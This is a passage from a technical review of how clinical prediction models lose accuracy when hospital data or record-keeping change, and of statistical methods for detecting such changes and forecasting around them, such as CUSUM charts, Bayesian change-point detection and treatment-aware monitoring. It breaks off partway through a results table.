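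In *AI Gone Astray*, a technical supplement to an investigation by the news site STAT, Yang, Karstens and colleagues examined another abrupt change at the Boston hospital, its move to new diagnosis codes in October 2015. They built sepsis models from the published input lists of two commercial products, trained them on patients from 2008 to 2010 and tested them on later patients. The table gives the AUROC of a recurrent neural network with three sets of inputs.

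| Inputs | Random split, all years | 2008–10 | 2011–13 | 2014–16 | 2017–19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vital signs, tests, treatments and diagnosis codes | 0.787 | 0.729 | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.525 |
| The same without diagnosis codes | 0.783 | 0.716 | 0.731 | 0.721 | 0.671 |
| Six vital signs and age | 0.764 | 0.723 | 0.726 | 0.730 | 0.707 |

With diagnosis codes, the network had the highest score in the table on the random split, but it ended up barely better than chance after the switch to new codes. Without them, it lost almost no accuracy between 2011–13 and 2014–16. The codes had added very little accuracy to begin with, and after the switch they made the network worse than it was without them, presumably because a patient with diabetes under a new code looked like a patient without diabetes.

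The damage depended on the type of model. The score for logistic regression with the same inputs fell from 0.706 to 0.626 over the decade. Without the codes, it fell from 0.715 to 0.633, so the codes had little to do with the decline.

In the last period, even the network without codes fell from 0.721 to 0.671, so something else had changed. Yang and colleagues found that the average recorded start of sepsis had moved from 9 to 12 hours into the stay, while staff were taking fewer microbiology samples in the first ten hours. Their definition of sepsis requires an order for such a sample, so a change in testing habits moves the recorded start even if patients fall ill at the same time. The models tested were reconstructions of the commercial models, and the researchers did not retrain them as a hospital might have done.

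### How common the losses are

Studies of a single famous change provide little evidence about how often models fail. In *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims*, Ji, Alaa and Sontag (2023) looked for failures systematically, using data on 1.6 million people, mostly in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. They predicted 242 outcomes over the next three months: 100 new diagnoses, 100 abnormal laboratory results and 42 kinds of procedure.

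For each outcome and year, they compared two models on the same patients:

loss from using an old model = AUROC of this year's model on this year's patients − AUROC of last year's model on this year's patients

The researchers compared last year's model with a newly trained one on this year's patients. They counted a shift if the new model's AUROC was more than 0.01 higher and the difference was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Comparing last year's model on last year's patients with the same model on this year's patients can hide a shift or suggest one that didn't happen. In 2020, the share of people having a colonoscopy fell from 1.2% to 0.8%. The 2019 model's AUROC was higher in 2020 than in 2019, but a model trained on 2020 data did much better still. A model for slow blood clotting scored worse in 2018 than in 2017, but so did a newly trained one, so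 2018 was harder to predict.

The 1,010 combinations of outcome and year divide as follows.

| Type of outcome | Shifts before 2020 | Shifts in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses | 2 of 200 | 33 of 100 |
| Laboratory results | 32 of 400 | 19 of 100 |
| Procedures | 2 of 168 | 10 of 42 |
| All | 36 of 768 (5%) | 62 of 242 (26%) |

Of the 242 outcomes, 167 never had a population-wide shift, not even in the first year of the pandemic. For most outcomes in most years, the previous year's model was about as good as a new one.

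The shifts before 2020 were mainly in laboratory results, and some came from changes in record-keeping. Between 2017 and 2018, laboratories switched formulas for estimating kidney function and filed the results under a different code. A model could correctly predict poor kidney function and still be scored as wrong because the result appeared under the other code. When Ji and colleagues merged the six kidney-function outcomes into one, the 2017 and 2018 models both had an AUROC of about 0.91 on 2018 patients.

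Another shift came when Medicare, the US public insurer mostly for older people, stopped paying for inpatient consultations. Among its members, the share with a recorded consultation fell from 1.3% in 2018 to 0.4% in 2019, while among other people it stayed at 0.4%. The models had no input for insurance type and used heart failure, which is much more common among Medicare members, as a rough substitute. Among people with heart failure, the rate fell from 7.5% to 1.8%. The same diagnosis now implied a much lower chance of a consultation, which is concept drift, even though the patients' health had not changed.

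The scan could miss a gradual loss. A model that lost 0.005 of AUROC every year would never cross the threshold of 0.01, but would be 0.025 worse after five years. The scan would also miss a loss of calibration alone.

Ji and colleagues also searched each task for a group of patients in whom the old model did worse, and found one in 93.0% of tasks. This figure probably exaggerates the problem, because the search could use the outcome itself to define the group. Suppose nothing has changed, and two models give a patient risks of 10% and 12% only because they learned from different samples. Among patients who go on to have the outcome, the higher risk is the better prediction. A search that uses the outcome can therefore select patients for whom the newer model happened to be right, and that model will look better in the group even though neither is better overall. Testing on held-out patients,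 as the researchers did, doesn't remove this advantage. A hospital needs to find groups it can recognise before the outcome occurs, and the 93.0% figure doesn't measure how many tasks have such a group.

### Gradual decline and calibration

Li and colleagues studied a decade in which no single event stands out. They used the records of 1.1 million adults in England to predict heart failure, stroke and coronary heart disease within five years. They trained QRISK3, two other established risk scores, several random forests and a transformer on people who entered the study before 2000, then tested them on people who entered in each year up to 2010.

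Every model's AUROC fell as the gap widened, more for heart failure and stroke than for coronary disease. The transformer and the random forests declined more than the risk scores, though the transformer was still the most accurate. The distributions of most inputs had barely changed, except for blood pressure and smoking status, so Li and colleagues suspect that the relation between the inputs and disease had changed.

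Calibration also worsened, most of all for heart failure, whose recorded frequency changed substantially over the period. For example, if a disease becomes a quarter less common in every type of patient, only 3% of the people a model gives a 4% risk will have it, although the model will still rank patients correctly by risk.

The researchers then trained a new model each year, with the five-year gap for outcomes. This kept the AUROC within 2% across the test years but barely improved calibration. The gap is a likely reason, because even a new model reflects the disease rate of people who entered at least five years earlier. The way the researchers chose patients may also have contributed. They included everyone who developed the disease, but included others only if their records ran for the full five years. This inflates the recorded disease rate, by an amount that varies if the share of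 people who leave their doctor's practice changes from year to year.

*Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) evaluates six models for delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury at two German hospitals, a community hospital and a heart and diabetes centre. Staff of Dedalus HealthCare, a health software company, helped build and evaluate the models. None of the models had a statistically significant change in AUROC over the three or four test years, which included the start of the pandemic, but the community hospital's sepsis model raised more alerts every year.

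| Community hospital, sepsis | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.963 | 0.964 | 0.955 | 0.956 |
| Patients with sepsis | 1.67% | 1.49% | 1.24% | 1.66% |
| Patients with an alert | 11.86% | 13.12% | 14.65% | 17.17% |

The model flagged 45% more patients in 2021 than in 2018, although sepsis was equally common in both years. For each patient with sepsis, staff had about ten flagged patients to check instead of seven. The rise began before Covid-19, and the researchers link it to the growing number of entries in each patient's record. At the heart centre, however, alert rates stayed flat even though records also grew longer.

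The calibration of the delirium and sepsis models shifted, while that of the kidney-injury models did not. To test whether this was because kidney injury is more common and supplies more data, the researchers reduced its sample size and frequency, and calibration still held. Their preferred explanation is the source of the labels. The delirium and sepsis labels came from hospitals' discharge diagnosis codes, which vary with coding habits, while the kidney-injury labels came from a fixed rule applied to laboratory values.

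They conclude that the shifts did no clinical harm, because a measure that weighs true alerts against false ones did not differ significantly between years. That is reassuring about the models' overall value, but staff on a ward with 45% more alerts may not be reassured. They also scored the models at the end of each hospital stay, when the record is complete. Predictions made on the first day, from much less data, could be more sensitive to change. Still, the pattern matches that of the emergency department near Perth, where calibration worsened while the AUROC held steady.

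### Changes in what staff record

Many of the losses described so far arose from changes in the records rather than in the patients. Studies since 2025 have examined this cause more directly by looking at which parts of a record remain useful when staff measure patients differently.

Jeanselme and colleagues, who defined clinical presence shift, used the weekend as a natural experiment. They used data on 31,692 intensive-care patients from the Boston hospital, including results from 21 laboratory tests in the first 24 hours. They trained one model on weekday admissions and another on weekend admissions, then tested both on the same held-out weekend patients. As in the claims scan, using the same test patients for both models removes the effect of weekend patients being sicker.

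They report that models which ignored the timing and choice of tests were less accurate and less robust to the move from weekdays to weekends. Their own model was more robust because it is also trained to predict when the next tests will happen and which tests they will be. They acknowledge that their theory covers only very small changes in the data. The difference between weekdays and weekends in one hospital probably comes closer to meeting that condition than the difference between two hospitals.

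Pike (2026), in *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, tested the larger move. His models use data from the first 48 hours of intensive care to predict death in hospital. He trained them on 7,762 patients from the Boston hospital, using three sets of inputs. The first has mainly the latest values, the second adds trajectories (trends, extremes and variability), and the third also adds observation patterns (how often and when staff took measurements). The table gives the AUROC.

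| Test patients | Latest values | With trajectories | With observation patterns too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same hospital, later years (21,682) | 0.849 | 0.870 | 0.876 |
| 204 other hospitals (43,878) | 0.790 | 0.819 | 0.818 |

Trajectories helped in both settings, but observation patterns helped only in the hospital where the model had learned them. In other hospitals, their average effect was close to zero, and they made predictions slightly worse when each hospital was weighted equally. Pike cites two other 2026 studies, on deaths from sepsis and on kidney injury, that raise similar doubts about observation patterns.

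The patterns improved predictions when Pike trained on the other hospitals' data instead, both in hospitals new to the model and in Boston, even after he cut the training set to the original 7,762 patients. Adding more Boston patients to the original training set did not have this effect. A model may therefore need to learn from many measurement habits before it can distinguish measurements taken because a doctor was worried from those taken out of local routine. The hospitals also differ in their patients and in how they define variables, so variety of habits is only the most plausible explanation.

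Pike also artificially removed measurements from the records, which imitates the running example of a new system that stores fewer blood pressures. He kept about a quarter of each patient's measurements, either at random or spread evenly over the 48 hours. He scored the predictions with log loss, which penalises a model for giving a low probability to what actually happened, so lower is better. With observation patterns, log loss was 0.043 higher for the random selection than for the even one, although the number of measurements was the same. With trajectories alone, it was only 0.007 higher.

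Removing the last 12 hours of measurements raised log loss more than removing the same number at random, by 0.032 when the model used observation patterns and by 0.007 when it did not. On real wards, staff decide what to measure based on how a patient looks, so a change there would not remove measurements this neatly. But the experiment isolates the effect of recording because the patients and their outcomes stay the same.

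### Signs of a loss in the inputs alone

A hospital could detect a loss of accuracy without waiting for outcomes if such losses reliably accompanied shifts in the inputs. In December 2025, Fernández-Narro and colleagues tested whether they do on the Boston data, where the years had fallen into two clusters around the change of diagnosis codes. They used 239,246 admissions, 2.9% of which ended in death. For each of the twelve years, they trained a model to predict death in hospital and tested it on patients from every year.

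The models did best on years from their own side of the code change, even though the researchers had first mapped the old and new codes to the same broad chapters. The death rate was stable, so label shift was not the cause. The researchers then grouped the years by model performance and compared these groups with the earlier ones based on inputs. For the random forest models, the two groupings matched more closely than expected by chance on all six performance measures (P values of 0.02 to 0.03).

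This evidence is weaker than it seems because the test treats twelve consecutive years as independent observations. The inputs split into an earlier and a later block after 2014, but the test would have given a P value below 0.05 if performance had split after any year from 2012 to 2016. Any lasting change in performance in the middle of the period would therefore have seemed to match the split in the inputs, even if the two were unrelated.

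The admission dates are another source of doubt. The public data give only a three-year range for each admission, so the researchers assigned a year that may be off by one, and they warn that this could make the break look sharper than it was. They reached the same conclusions when they repeated the analysis with the original three-year groups, but those groups give only four time points, too few for this test to reach significance.

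The study therefore supports a link between input shifts and accuracy at one large change whose date was already known. It cannot show how often input shifts would raise a false alarm, or how often a model would fail while its inputs looked normal. The colonoscopy and heart failure examples suggest that both rates depend on whether the change involves inputs that the model relies on. Hospitals replace their record systems in different years, so researchers could test this more fairly by comparing many hospitals around their own switching dates, with hospitals that did not switch that year as controls.

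## How to detect a change while a model is in use

A hospital can monitor a model's inputs, its predictions, its forecast errors or patient outcomes. These become available at different times, and monitoring any one of them can miss some changes.

| What to monitor | When it becomes available | Changes it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | At once | A new relation between inputs and outcome |
| Predictions | At once | The same, and input changes that leave the predictions alike |
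| Forecast errors | Once the forecast minutes or hours have passed | Changes to which the model has already adapted |
| Outcomes | Days to years later | Few, but treatment can distort them |

Patient outcomes are the most direct evidence that a model's accuracy has changed, but they are also the slowest to collect. Suppose a model correctly predicts a 2% death rate, and the true rate then rises to 3%. It would take about 1,800 patients for the gap between the predicted and observed rates to reach three standard errors. A hospital that admits 50 patients a day would need five weeks to admit that many, plus the time it takes for the deaths to occur.

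Inputs arrive sooner than outcomes but can look normal while a model fails. For example, monitoring inputs would have missed the effect of Medicare's new payment rule for consultations, because patients' recorded health stayed the same.

### CUSUM charts

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up small deviations from an expected level until the total is too large to be plausible as chance. E. S. Page introduced it in 1954 for industrial inspection. In the blood pressure example, where stable readings scatter around 80 mmHg with a standard deviation of 5, a chart that looks for falls works as follows:

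1. Express each reading as z, the number of standard deviations by which it lies below 80.
2. Subtract an allowance, usually 0.5, so that the sum tends to shrink while the pressure is stable.
3. Add the result to the running sum S, and reset S to zero if it becomes negative.
4. Raise an alarm when S passes a threshold.

As a formula, S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + z_t − 0.5).

Suppose that at 10:00 the pressure falls by only 5 mmHg, to 75.

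| Time | Reading (mmHg) | z | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:58 | 83 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 9:59 | 78 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 10:00 | 76 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 10:01 | 71 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 10:02 | 79 | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| 10:03 | 73 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| 10:04 | 74 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| 10:05 | 77 | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| 10:06 | 70 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| 10:07 | 72 | 1.6 | 5.6 |

None of these readings would be alarming alone. The alarm comes at 10:06 with a threshold of 4 and at 10:07 with a threshold of 5. The sum was last at zero at 9:59, which gives an estimate of when the fall began.

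A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms and a longer detection delay. The next table gives the standard textbook averages for a chart that detects both rises and falls, with an allowance of 0.5.

| Threshold | Readings between false alarms | Delay for a shift of 2.5 mmHg | Delay for 5 mmHg | Delay for 20 mmHg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 168 | 26.6 | 8.4 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 465 | 38.0 | 10.4 | 2.0 |

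An approximation by the statistician David Siegmund gives nearly the same numbers. The average number of readings before an alarm is about

(e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1)/(2Δ²)

where Δ is the shift minus the allowance and b is the threshold plus 1.166, all in standard deviations. For a threshold of 5 and a shift of one standard deviation, Δ is 0.5 and the formula gives 10.3 readings. With no shift, Δ is −0.5 and the formula gives 938 readings for a chart that looks only for falls. Looking for rises as well doubles the rate of false alarms, to one in 469 readings.

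Whether these rates are acceptable depends on how often readings arrive. With one reading a minute, a threshold of 5 gives each stable patient a false alarm about every eight hours, and a ward of 20 such patients has one every 23 minutes. If a hospital plots one value a week for a whole model, the same chart gives a false alarm about every nine years but takes ten weeks to detect a shift of one standard deviation.

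The table also assumes independent readings and a known normal level. Vital signs wander, so a chart of raw readings will give false alarms more often than the table shows.

### Bayesian online change point detection

Bayesian online change point detection, which Adams and MacKay described in 2007, gives the probability that a change has happened, whereas a CUSUM chart only raises an alarm. After every reading, the Bayesian method calculates a probability for each possible run length, which is the number of readings since the last change.

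Let c be the assumed chance of a change at any minute. When a reading arrives, the method gives each possibility a weight:

weight of a continuing run = its previous probability × (1 − c) × density of the reading, given the earlier readings in the run

weight of a new run = c × density of the reading, given no earlier readings

Dividing each weight by their total turns them into probabilities.

Suppose that 20 stable readings have averaged 80 mmHg, the noise has a standard deviation of 5, and c is 1%. Before any readings from a new regime arrive, the method assumes that regime's level is normally distributed around 80 with a standard deviation of 15. For simplicity, it starts with zero probability that a change has already happened. The pressure then drops, and the monitor shows 68, 63 and 59.

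| Time | Reading | No change | Change at 10:00 | Change at 10:01 | Change at 10:02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | 68 | 96.3% | 3.7% | – | – |
| 10:01 | 63 | 21.7% | 71.1% | 7.2% | – |
| 10:02 | 59 | under 0.1% | 88.2% | 11.4% | 0.4% |

After two readings, the probability of a change is 78%. It was 94% in the earlier example with the same two readings, because the model there already had the correct new level. By the third reading, the uncertainty is mostly about when the change happened. A forecasting model can use these probabilities as the weights for Bayesian model averaging.

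A stray reading raises the probability of a change only briefly. If the monitor showed 60 at 10:00 and 80 at 10:01, the probability would jump to 75% and then drop to 8%. Staff still have to choose the probability at which an alarm sounds, and the result depends on the assumed noise and on c. If the assumed noise is too small, the method will treat ordinary variation as a series of changes.

### Monitoring inputs at the Mayo Clinic

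A related Bayesian method works on whole days of hospital data. *Bayes Watch* (Murph, Storlie and colleagues, 2023) applies it to a Mayo Clinic model that predicts which patients will need a palliative care consultation within seven days. The model's inputs had changed without warning before. In one case, the units of a laboratory test changed and nobody told the modelling team.

Bayes Watch groups the days into regimes and estimates, for each day, the probability that a new regime began. It reports a change point if that probability is above 0.5. For each variable with missing values, the researchers add an indicator of whether the value is missing. The method can therefore detect a clinical presence shift even if the recorded values look the same as before.

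To find the variables responsible, the researchers measure the distance between the distributions before and after the change, then measure it again, leaving out one variable at a time. For example, if leaving out a variable reduces the distance from 0.8 to 0.2, that variable accounts for 75% of the change.

The method was run in hindsight on two periods in 2020. In the data from mid-May to mid-June, it found one change, in early June, when many variables suddenly fell to zero. A fault in the data pipeline had cut off patients' records of earlier care. The model kept running because a patient may legitimately have no such records, and the team noticed the fault only several days later.

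The February data contained a subtler change, dated to 13 and 14 February in the paper's results but to late February in its discussion. The main signs were a change in neutrophil counts and more missing values for troponin, a blood test for heart damage. Doctors order troponin when they suspect a serious heart problem, so a missing test affects the model's predictions. The researchers found no policy change to explain the shift and could not rule out a random anomaly.

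Murph and colleagues say that the method would have caught the June fault on its first day. This is plausible for such a large change, but they analysed the whole month at once, so the method could use data from later days to confirm the change. The method outperformed two standard techniques in simulations, but these also used complete 30-day series, with the change after day 14, so they did not measure detection delay in live use.

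The method may also raise false alarms because it treats all observations as independent, even those from the same patient. The June data contain 298,039 observations from 8,060 patients, about 37 each, so a few unusual patients with long stays could look like a change in the whole hospital. Large changes can also hide small ones, so the researchers suggest running the method again on only the data after a large change.

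### Detection from predictions, without outcomes

Monitoring a model's predictions reduces many inputs to one number and ignores input changes that don't affect its predictions. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) monitored predictions in this way in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, using records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Their model predicts every 24 hours whether a patient will die in hospital within two weeks.

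Researchers compared a model's predictions for a reference group with its predictions for newer patients, using a test called maximum mean discrepancy. The test compares how similar the predictions are within each group with how similar they are between groups. A large difference suggests that the groups come from different distributions.

The test detected a shift when a model trained at community hospitals moved to academic hospitals, but not in the other direction. At one hospital, it detected changes in how many BNP and D-dimer tests staff ordered, which are blood tests that help diagnose heart failure and blood clots. Among patients with respiratory disease, the AUROC was 0.12 lower after these changes. The article gives conflicting dates, so it is unclear which blood test changed first. The shift test detected nothing when two other hospitals upgraded their troponin test.

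Researchers found no shift when they pooled data from the whole pandemic period, but they found one in April 2020, during the first wave, when they used a rolling 14-day window. Pooling several months can therefore hide a short change.

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues posted an earlier version of the study in March 2023 as *Diagnosing and remediating harmful data shifts*. It used 109,802 patient encounters and a different test, and counted any statistically significant shift as harmful. One such shift, in patients aged 45 to 64, came with no fall in AUROC, so a significant difference between groups is not enough to show that a model has become worse.

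A test can also miss a change because it has too few patients. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital group in Mississauga, near Toronto. Their classifier's AUROC stayed stable through the first wave of Covid-19, while a test on the images and the classifier's outputs detected the change, with a delay. When they artificially raised the share of male patients, a test on 4,000 images became significant only after a 40% increase, and a test on 500 images never did. A small clinic might need months to take 4,000 X-rays, so its alarm could come too late to be useful.

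The test's sensitivity also depended on the new patients' age. A 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35 was enough to trigger it, but an increase in patients aged 65 and over had to reach 30%. Kore and colleagues could not explain the difference.

Repeated testing adds false alarms. If nothing changes, a daily test at the 5% level will be significant on about 18 days a year, although overlapping windows will bunch those days together. At the 1% level, which worked best for Subasri and colleagues when they used the alarms to trigger updates, it will be significant on about four. A method for continuous use has to account for this repeated testing, as the title of *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) implies.

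### Why a useful model can look broken

Comparing predictions with outcomes would show whether accuracy has fallen, but a model that changes treatment also changes the outcomes. Suppose a model flags 100 patients with a predicted 40% risk of a complication and predicts a 5% risk for another 900. Both predictions are correct for patients who get only standard care. Staff then treat every flagged patient, which cuts the risk in that group to 10%.

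| Group | Patients | Complications with standard care | Complications when staff treat flagged patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, predicted risk 40% | 100 | 40 | 10 |
| Not flagged, predicted risk 5% | 900 | 45 | 45 |

The model has helped to prevent 30 complications, but it now seems to overstate the risk of flagged patients fourfold, and its AUROC has fallen from 0.70 to 0.54. A hospital that looked only at the apparent overstatement and the lower AUROC might switch it off.

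Ignoring the treated patients does not fully solve the problem. The remaining patients mostly have low predicted risk, and their mix changes as doctors come to trust the model more or less, so their average results can change even if the model stays equally accurate. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) proposes monitoring calibration among untreated patients at each level of predicted risk. If the model is correct, 40% of untreated patients with a predicted risk of 40% should have the complication, however many such patients doctors leave untreated.

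This works under either of two assumptions. One is that, among patients with the same predicted risk, the decision to treat is unrelated to what would have happened without treatment. The comparison can also adjust for other recorded factors that influence doctors. This assumption fails if doctors choose to treat the patients who look worse than their scores suggest. The untreated patients with a score of 40% might then have a complication rate of only 30%.

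The other assumption is that such a gap may exist but stays the same size over time. If the untreated rate is normally 30% instead of 40%, a rise to 45% still indicates a change of 15 percentage points. This assumption fails if doctors start to rely more on their own judgement, perhaps because they suspect the model has become worse.

The monitoring method is a form of CUSUM. Its simplest version adds up the outcome (1 or 0) minus the predicted risk for each untreated patient. A complication in a patient with a predicted risk of 10% adds 0.9, and an uneventful recovery subtracts 0.1. The method calculates these sums from every possible starting date and tracks the one with the largest absolute value.

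To set the alarm threshold, the method simulates outcomes for the same patients many times, assuming that nothing has changed. It then chooses a threshold for each point in time so that only a planned share of the simulated histories has raised an alarm by then. The threshold therefore adapts when the mix of untreated patients changes. The total chance of a false alarm stays near a chosen figure, such as 10% for the whole monitoring period, but false alarms were more common than planned when there was little initial data.

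Feng and colleagues also simulated doctors who trust the model too much, treating nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%. When the change mainly affected the highest-risk patients, the alarm came much later, because few of them were left untreated. When the change was largest at both ends of the risk scale, this excessive trust had little effect on when the alarm came. If doctors changed their treatment habits just as the model became less accurate, the chance of detecting the loss of accuracy fell by up to 30%. The researchers mention withholding the model's advice from a random group of patients, where that is ethical, to get better data.

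Another test of the method used past records from the University of California, San Francisco. A model trained on patients from January 2018 to May 2019 predicted nausea and vomiting after surgery, and monitoring began in mid-December 2019. The alarm came in late 2020, and the chart suggested that the change had begun that May, a detection delay of several months.

The example also shows how hard the assumptions are to check. Patients counted as treated only if they received at least two anti-nausea drugs, and the anaesthesia department changed how it gave these drugs during the pandemic. If it gave a single anti-nausea drug to more patients, nausea would become less common among the "untreated" even if the model were as good as before. The researchers list this change among several possible causes, along with a different mix of operations and the effects of Covid-19 on patients' health.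 They set the chance of a false alarm at 20%, so the alarm is a reason to investigate the model but doesn't prove that it has failed.

### Forecast errors as an alarm

A forecasting model's errors can help detect a change in a single patient. Grundy, Killick and Svetunkov (2025), in *Online detection of forecast model inadequacies using forecast errors*, run a CUSUM chart on one-step-ahead forecast errors. A good forecast already accounts for daily cycles, trends and autocorrelation, so its errors should be close to independent. The chart compares each error with the average error in a stable training period, so a forecast that is always 2 mmHg too high does not trigger it.

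The method works with any forecast, including a human expert's. It also avoids fitting a new model after each possible change. If a patient's blood pressure has a daily cycle, for example, fitting a new model takes at least a day of data after the change. To detect changes in variability, the researchers chart the squared errors. The average squared error rises by the increase in variance plus the square of any shift in the average error.

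The weakness is that a forecast partly adapts to the change it is supposed to reveal. Suppose a patient's readings follow the autoregressive process described earlier, with a = 0.8 and a standard deviation of 5 mmHg around a level of 80. The one-step errors then have a standard deviation of 3. If the level drops to 60, the first error is 20 mmHg, but the next forecasts are around 64, so their errors are only about 4 mmHg. The first error alone would trigger a CUSUM chart with a threshold of 5.

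A drop of 5 mmHg causes a first error of 5 mmHg and later errors of about 1 mmHg. The later errors are about a third of a standard deviation, which is less than the allowance, so the chart will probably miss the change.

A pretrained model can adapt almost completely to a change, so its forecast error can be low while the problem continues. Uray, Messineo and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Zero-Shot Foundation Models for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection*, applied TimesFM to sensor data from a water treatment plant. Its error rose sharply when a fault began and again when it ended, but was close to zero in between. The spikes lasted only while the 100-step look-back window contained data from both normal and faulty operation. A blood pressure that has settled at 55 mmHg would likewise be easy to forecast but still dangerous, so a forecast-error alarm also needs a fixed limit, such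 as 65 mmHg.

Psychiatrists have looked for similar warning signs in behaviour. In *Relapse prediction in schizophrenia through digital phenotyping* (2018), Barnett, Torous and colleagues used a phone app to follow 17 people with schizophrenia for up to three months. Days on which a person's movements or social contact departed from their usual pattern were 71% more frequent in the two weeks before a relapse than at other times.

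An anomaly is only a weak warning of relapse. If one day in 12 falls within the two weeks before a relapse, an anomaly raises the chance of a relapse within two weeks from about 8% to about 13%. The 71% is also very uncertain, because 17 people can have only a few relapses in three months.

### A change detector in pregnancy

*Dynamic Interpretable Change Point Detection for Physiological Data Analysis* (Yu, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2023) presents TiVaCPD, a method that detects changes without forecasting. For each day, it tests whether the readings before and after come from different distributions, and whether the correlations between measurements have changed. It can therefore detect a change in how heart rate and blood pressure move together even if the average of each stays the same.

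The researchers applied it to daily data from pregnant women's wearable devices, including sleep, skin temperature and activity, and scored how well it located the delivery date. Its F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of events detected, was 0.46, compared with 0 to 0.21 for the four other methods.

The test covered only the last ten days before delivery, so false alarms earlier in pregnancy did not count. In other tests, the researchers accepted a detection within about five time steps of the true change. If they did the same here, a method that picked one of the ten days at random would score about 0.5. TiVaCPD also works only in hindsight, because it needs readings from after each candidate day. For the days just before delivery, those readings can come from after the birth, so the method may be detecting the birth itself rather than a warning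 of it.

### Clinical tests of critical slowing down

Researchers have looked for the rise in autocorrelation that critical slowing down should produce before epileptic seizures and episodes of depression, with mixed results.

Maturana and colleagues (2020), in *Critical slowing down as a biomarker for seizure susceptibility*, used long-term recordings from electrodes in the brain and found that signs of slowing rose and fell in long cycles, with seizures more likely in certain parts of a cycle. *No evidence for critical slowing down prior to human epileptic seizures* (2019), by Wilkat, Rings and Lehnertz, reports a null result. Both findings could be correct, because slowing might mark days on which seizures are more likely without rising in a recognisable way before each one.

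For depression, Wichers, Groot and colleagues (2016) followed one man who reported his mood many times a day while he gradually reduced his antidepressant dose. Autocorrelation and variability in his reports rose before his symptoms returned. But data from one patient cannot show how often the same signs appear without a relapse.

Detecting a rise in autocorrelation also takes many readings, which may explain some null results. The standard error of an autocorrelation a estimated from n readings is about √((1 − a²)/n). Suppose a rises from 0.5 to 0.7, and a researcher compares 50 readings from before the rise with 50 from after it. The difference of 0.2 has a standard error of 0.16, so the researcher could easily miss the rise or see a similar difference by chance when a hasn't changed. With 500 readings in each period, the standard error is 0.05, which is small enough to detect the rise.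 A patient who reports their mood ten times a day would need 50 days to provide 500 readings, and may relapse sooner.

### Device updates that look like illness

A change in a wearable device's software can look like a change in its owner's health. In *Automated selection of changepoints using empirical P-values and trimming*, Quinn, Chung and Glass (2022) studied data from 298 Fitbit users with inflammatory bowel disease. After 19 July 2017, the users' median recorded deep sleep fell by five to six hours, and later rebounded several times. The researchers attribute these shifts to changes in how Fitbit calculates deep sleep, because it is very unlikely that so many people lost that much sleep at once.

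One method runs PELT on the daily median across users. It keeps adding change points while each one improves the fit by more than an extra change point does in simulated series with no further changes. It then removes any that fall within a steady or seasonal trend, such as people walking more in summer, because these trends are more likely to come from behaviour than from software.

Taking the median across users separates a change in one person from a change in the device. Before raising an alarm, a relapse detector could likewise compare the patient with other people who have the same device and software version. The version matters because manufacturers do not always update all devices on the same day and often do not announce the dates.

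## How to forecast when a change may lie ahead

Detection can start only once a change has begun, but information available earlier can improve the forecast. The best way to use that information depends on whether staff have the date of the change, a list of regimes the patient could move into, or an outside signal that tends to change first. Without any of these, they can only widen the prediction intervals.

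### Changes with a known date

Suppose an anaesthetist plans to inject a drug at 10:00 that lowers blood pressure from 80 to 60 mmHg on average, with a standard deviation of 8 mmHg between patients. Just after the injection, a model that predicts no change has a typical error of 22 mmHg. A model given the injection time and the drug's average effect has a typical error of 9.4 mmHg, which comes from differences between patients and noise in the readings.

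Dudley and colleagues, whose experiments on artificial sequences showed the value of the change time, also tested this idea on infectious disease data from Thailand for 1980 to 2021. They cut the data into episodes of 30 time steps around government policy changes. They forecast each episode with a pretrained model for tabular data, without retraining it. They gave the model the other episodes, including ones for different diseases, as examples.

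Each episode became a table with one row per time step. The columns held the step number, the scaled disease count and whether the policy should push the count up or down. Two of the three versions also included the distance to the policy change, either as a plain number or as waves. The policy always began at step 12 in the episode to forecast, but at a random step between 10 and 20 in the examples.

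The model forecast the next three steps from each origin. Either form of the distance information cut the mean absolute error by about 25% for origins just before the policy change. The advantage shrank after the change, when recent counts already reflected it.

All three versions had the expected direction of the change, and the examples showed roughly when changes occur. The 25% is therefore the gain from knowing the exact date rather than a rough one. The gain over having no warning could be larger, but a planner who knows the date of a policy may be wrong about the direction of the change.

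The researchers also forecast the next day's value of a US interest rate and a stock index. Adding the distance to the nearest scheduled interest-rate announcement again lowered the average error.

A model that uses the time until a change as an input needs training examples of similar changes. A hospital that is about to replace its record system can add a column for the number of days until the switch, but all its past data come from before the switch, so a model cannot learn from them what happens when the switch occurs. Records from hospitals that have already switched to the same system would be a better source.

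### Planned treatments

Besides a date, a treatment plan can give a model what staff will do in each future hour. *DRIFT* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) forecasts 27 vital signs and laboratory values for intensive-care patients up to 48 hours ahead. Its model receives the patient's history and future vasopressor schedule, which shows for each hour whether the drug is on, whether a course has just started, how long it has lasted and how long ago the last one ended.

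Models that forecast all the hours at once tend to make little use of a list of treatments. Models that forecast one hour at a time can follow the treatments more closely, but an error in one hour carries over into the next. DRIFT makes its main forecast all at once and uses an hour-by-hour model to correct it within fixed limits.

The table gives the mean absolute error for mean arterial pressure, in mmHg, on 6,046 admissions from MIMIC-IV, a database from the Boston hospital.

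| Model | 8 hours ahead | 24 hours ahead | 48 hours ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last reading | 11.02 | 12.40 | 13.64 |
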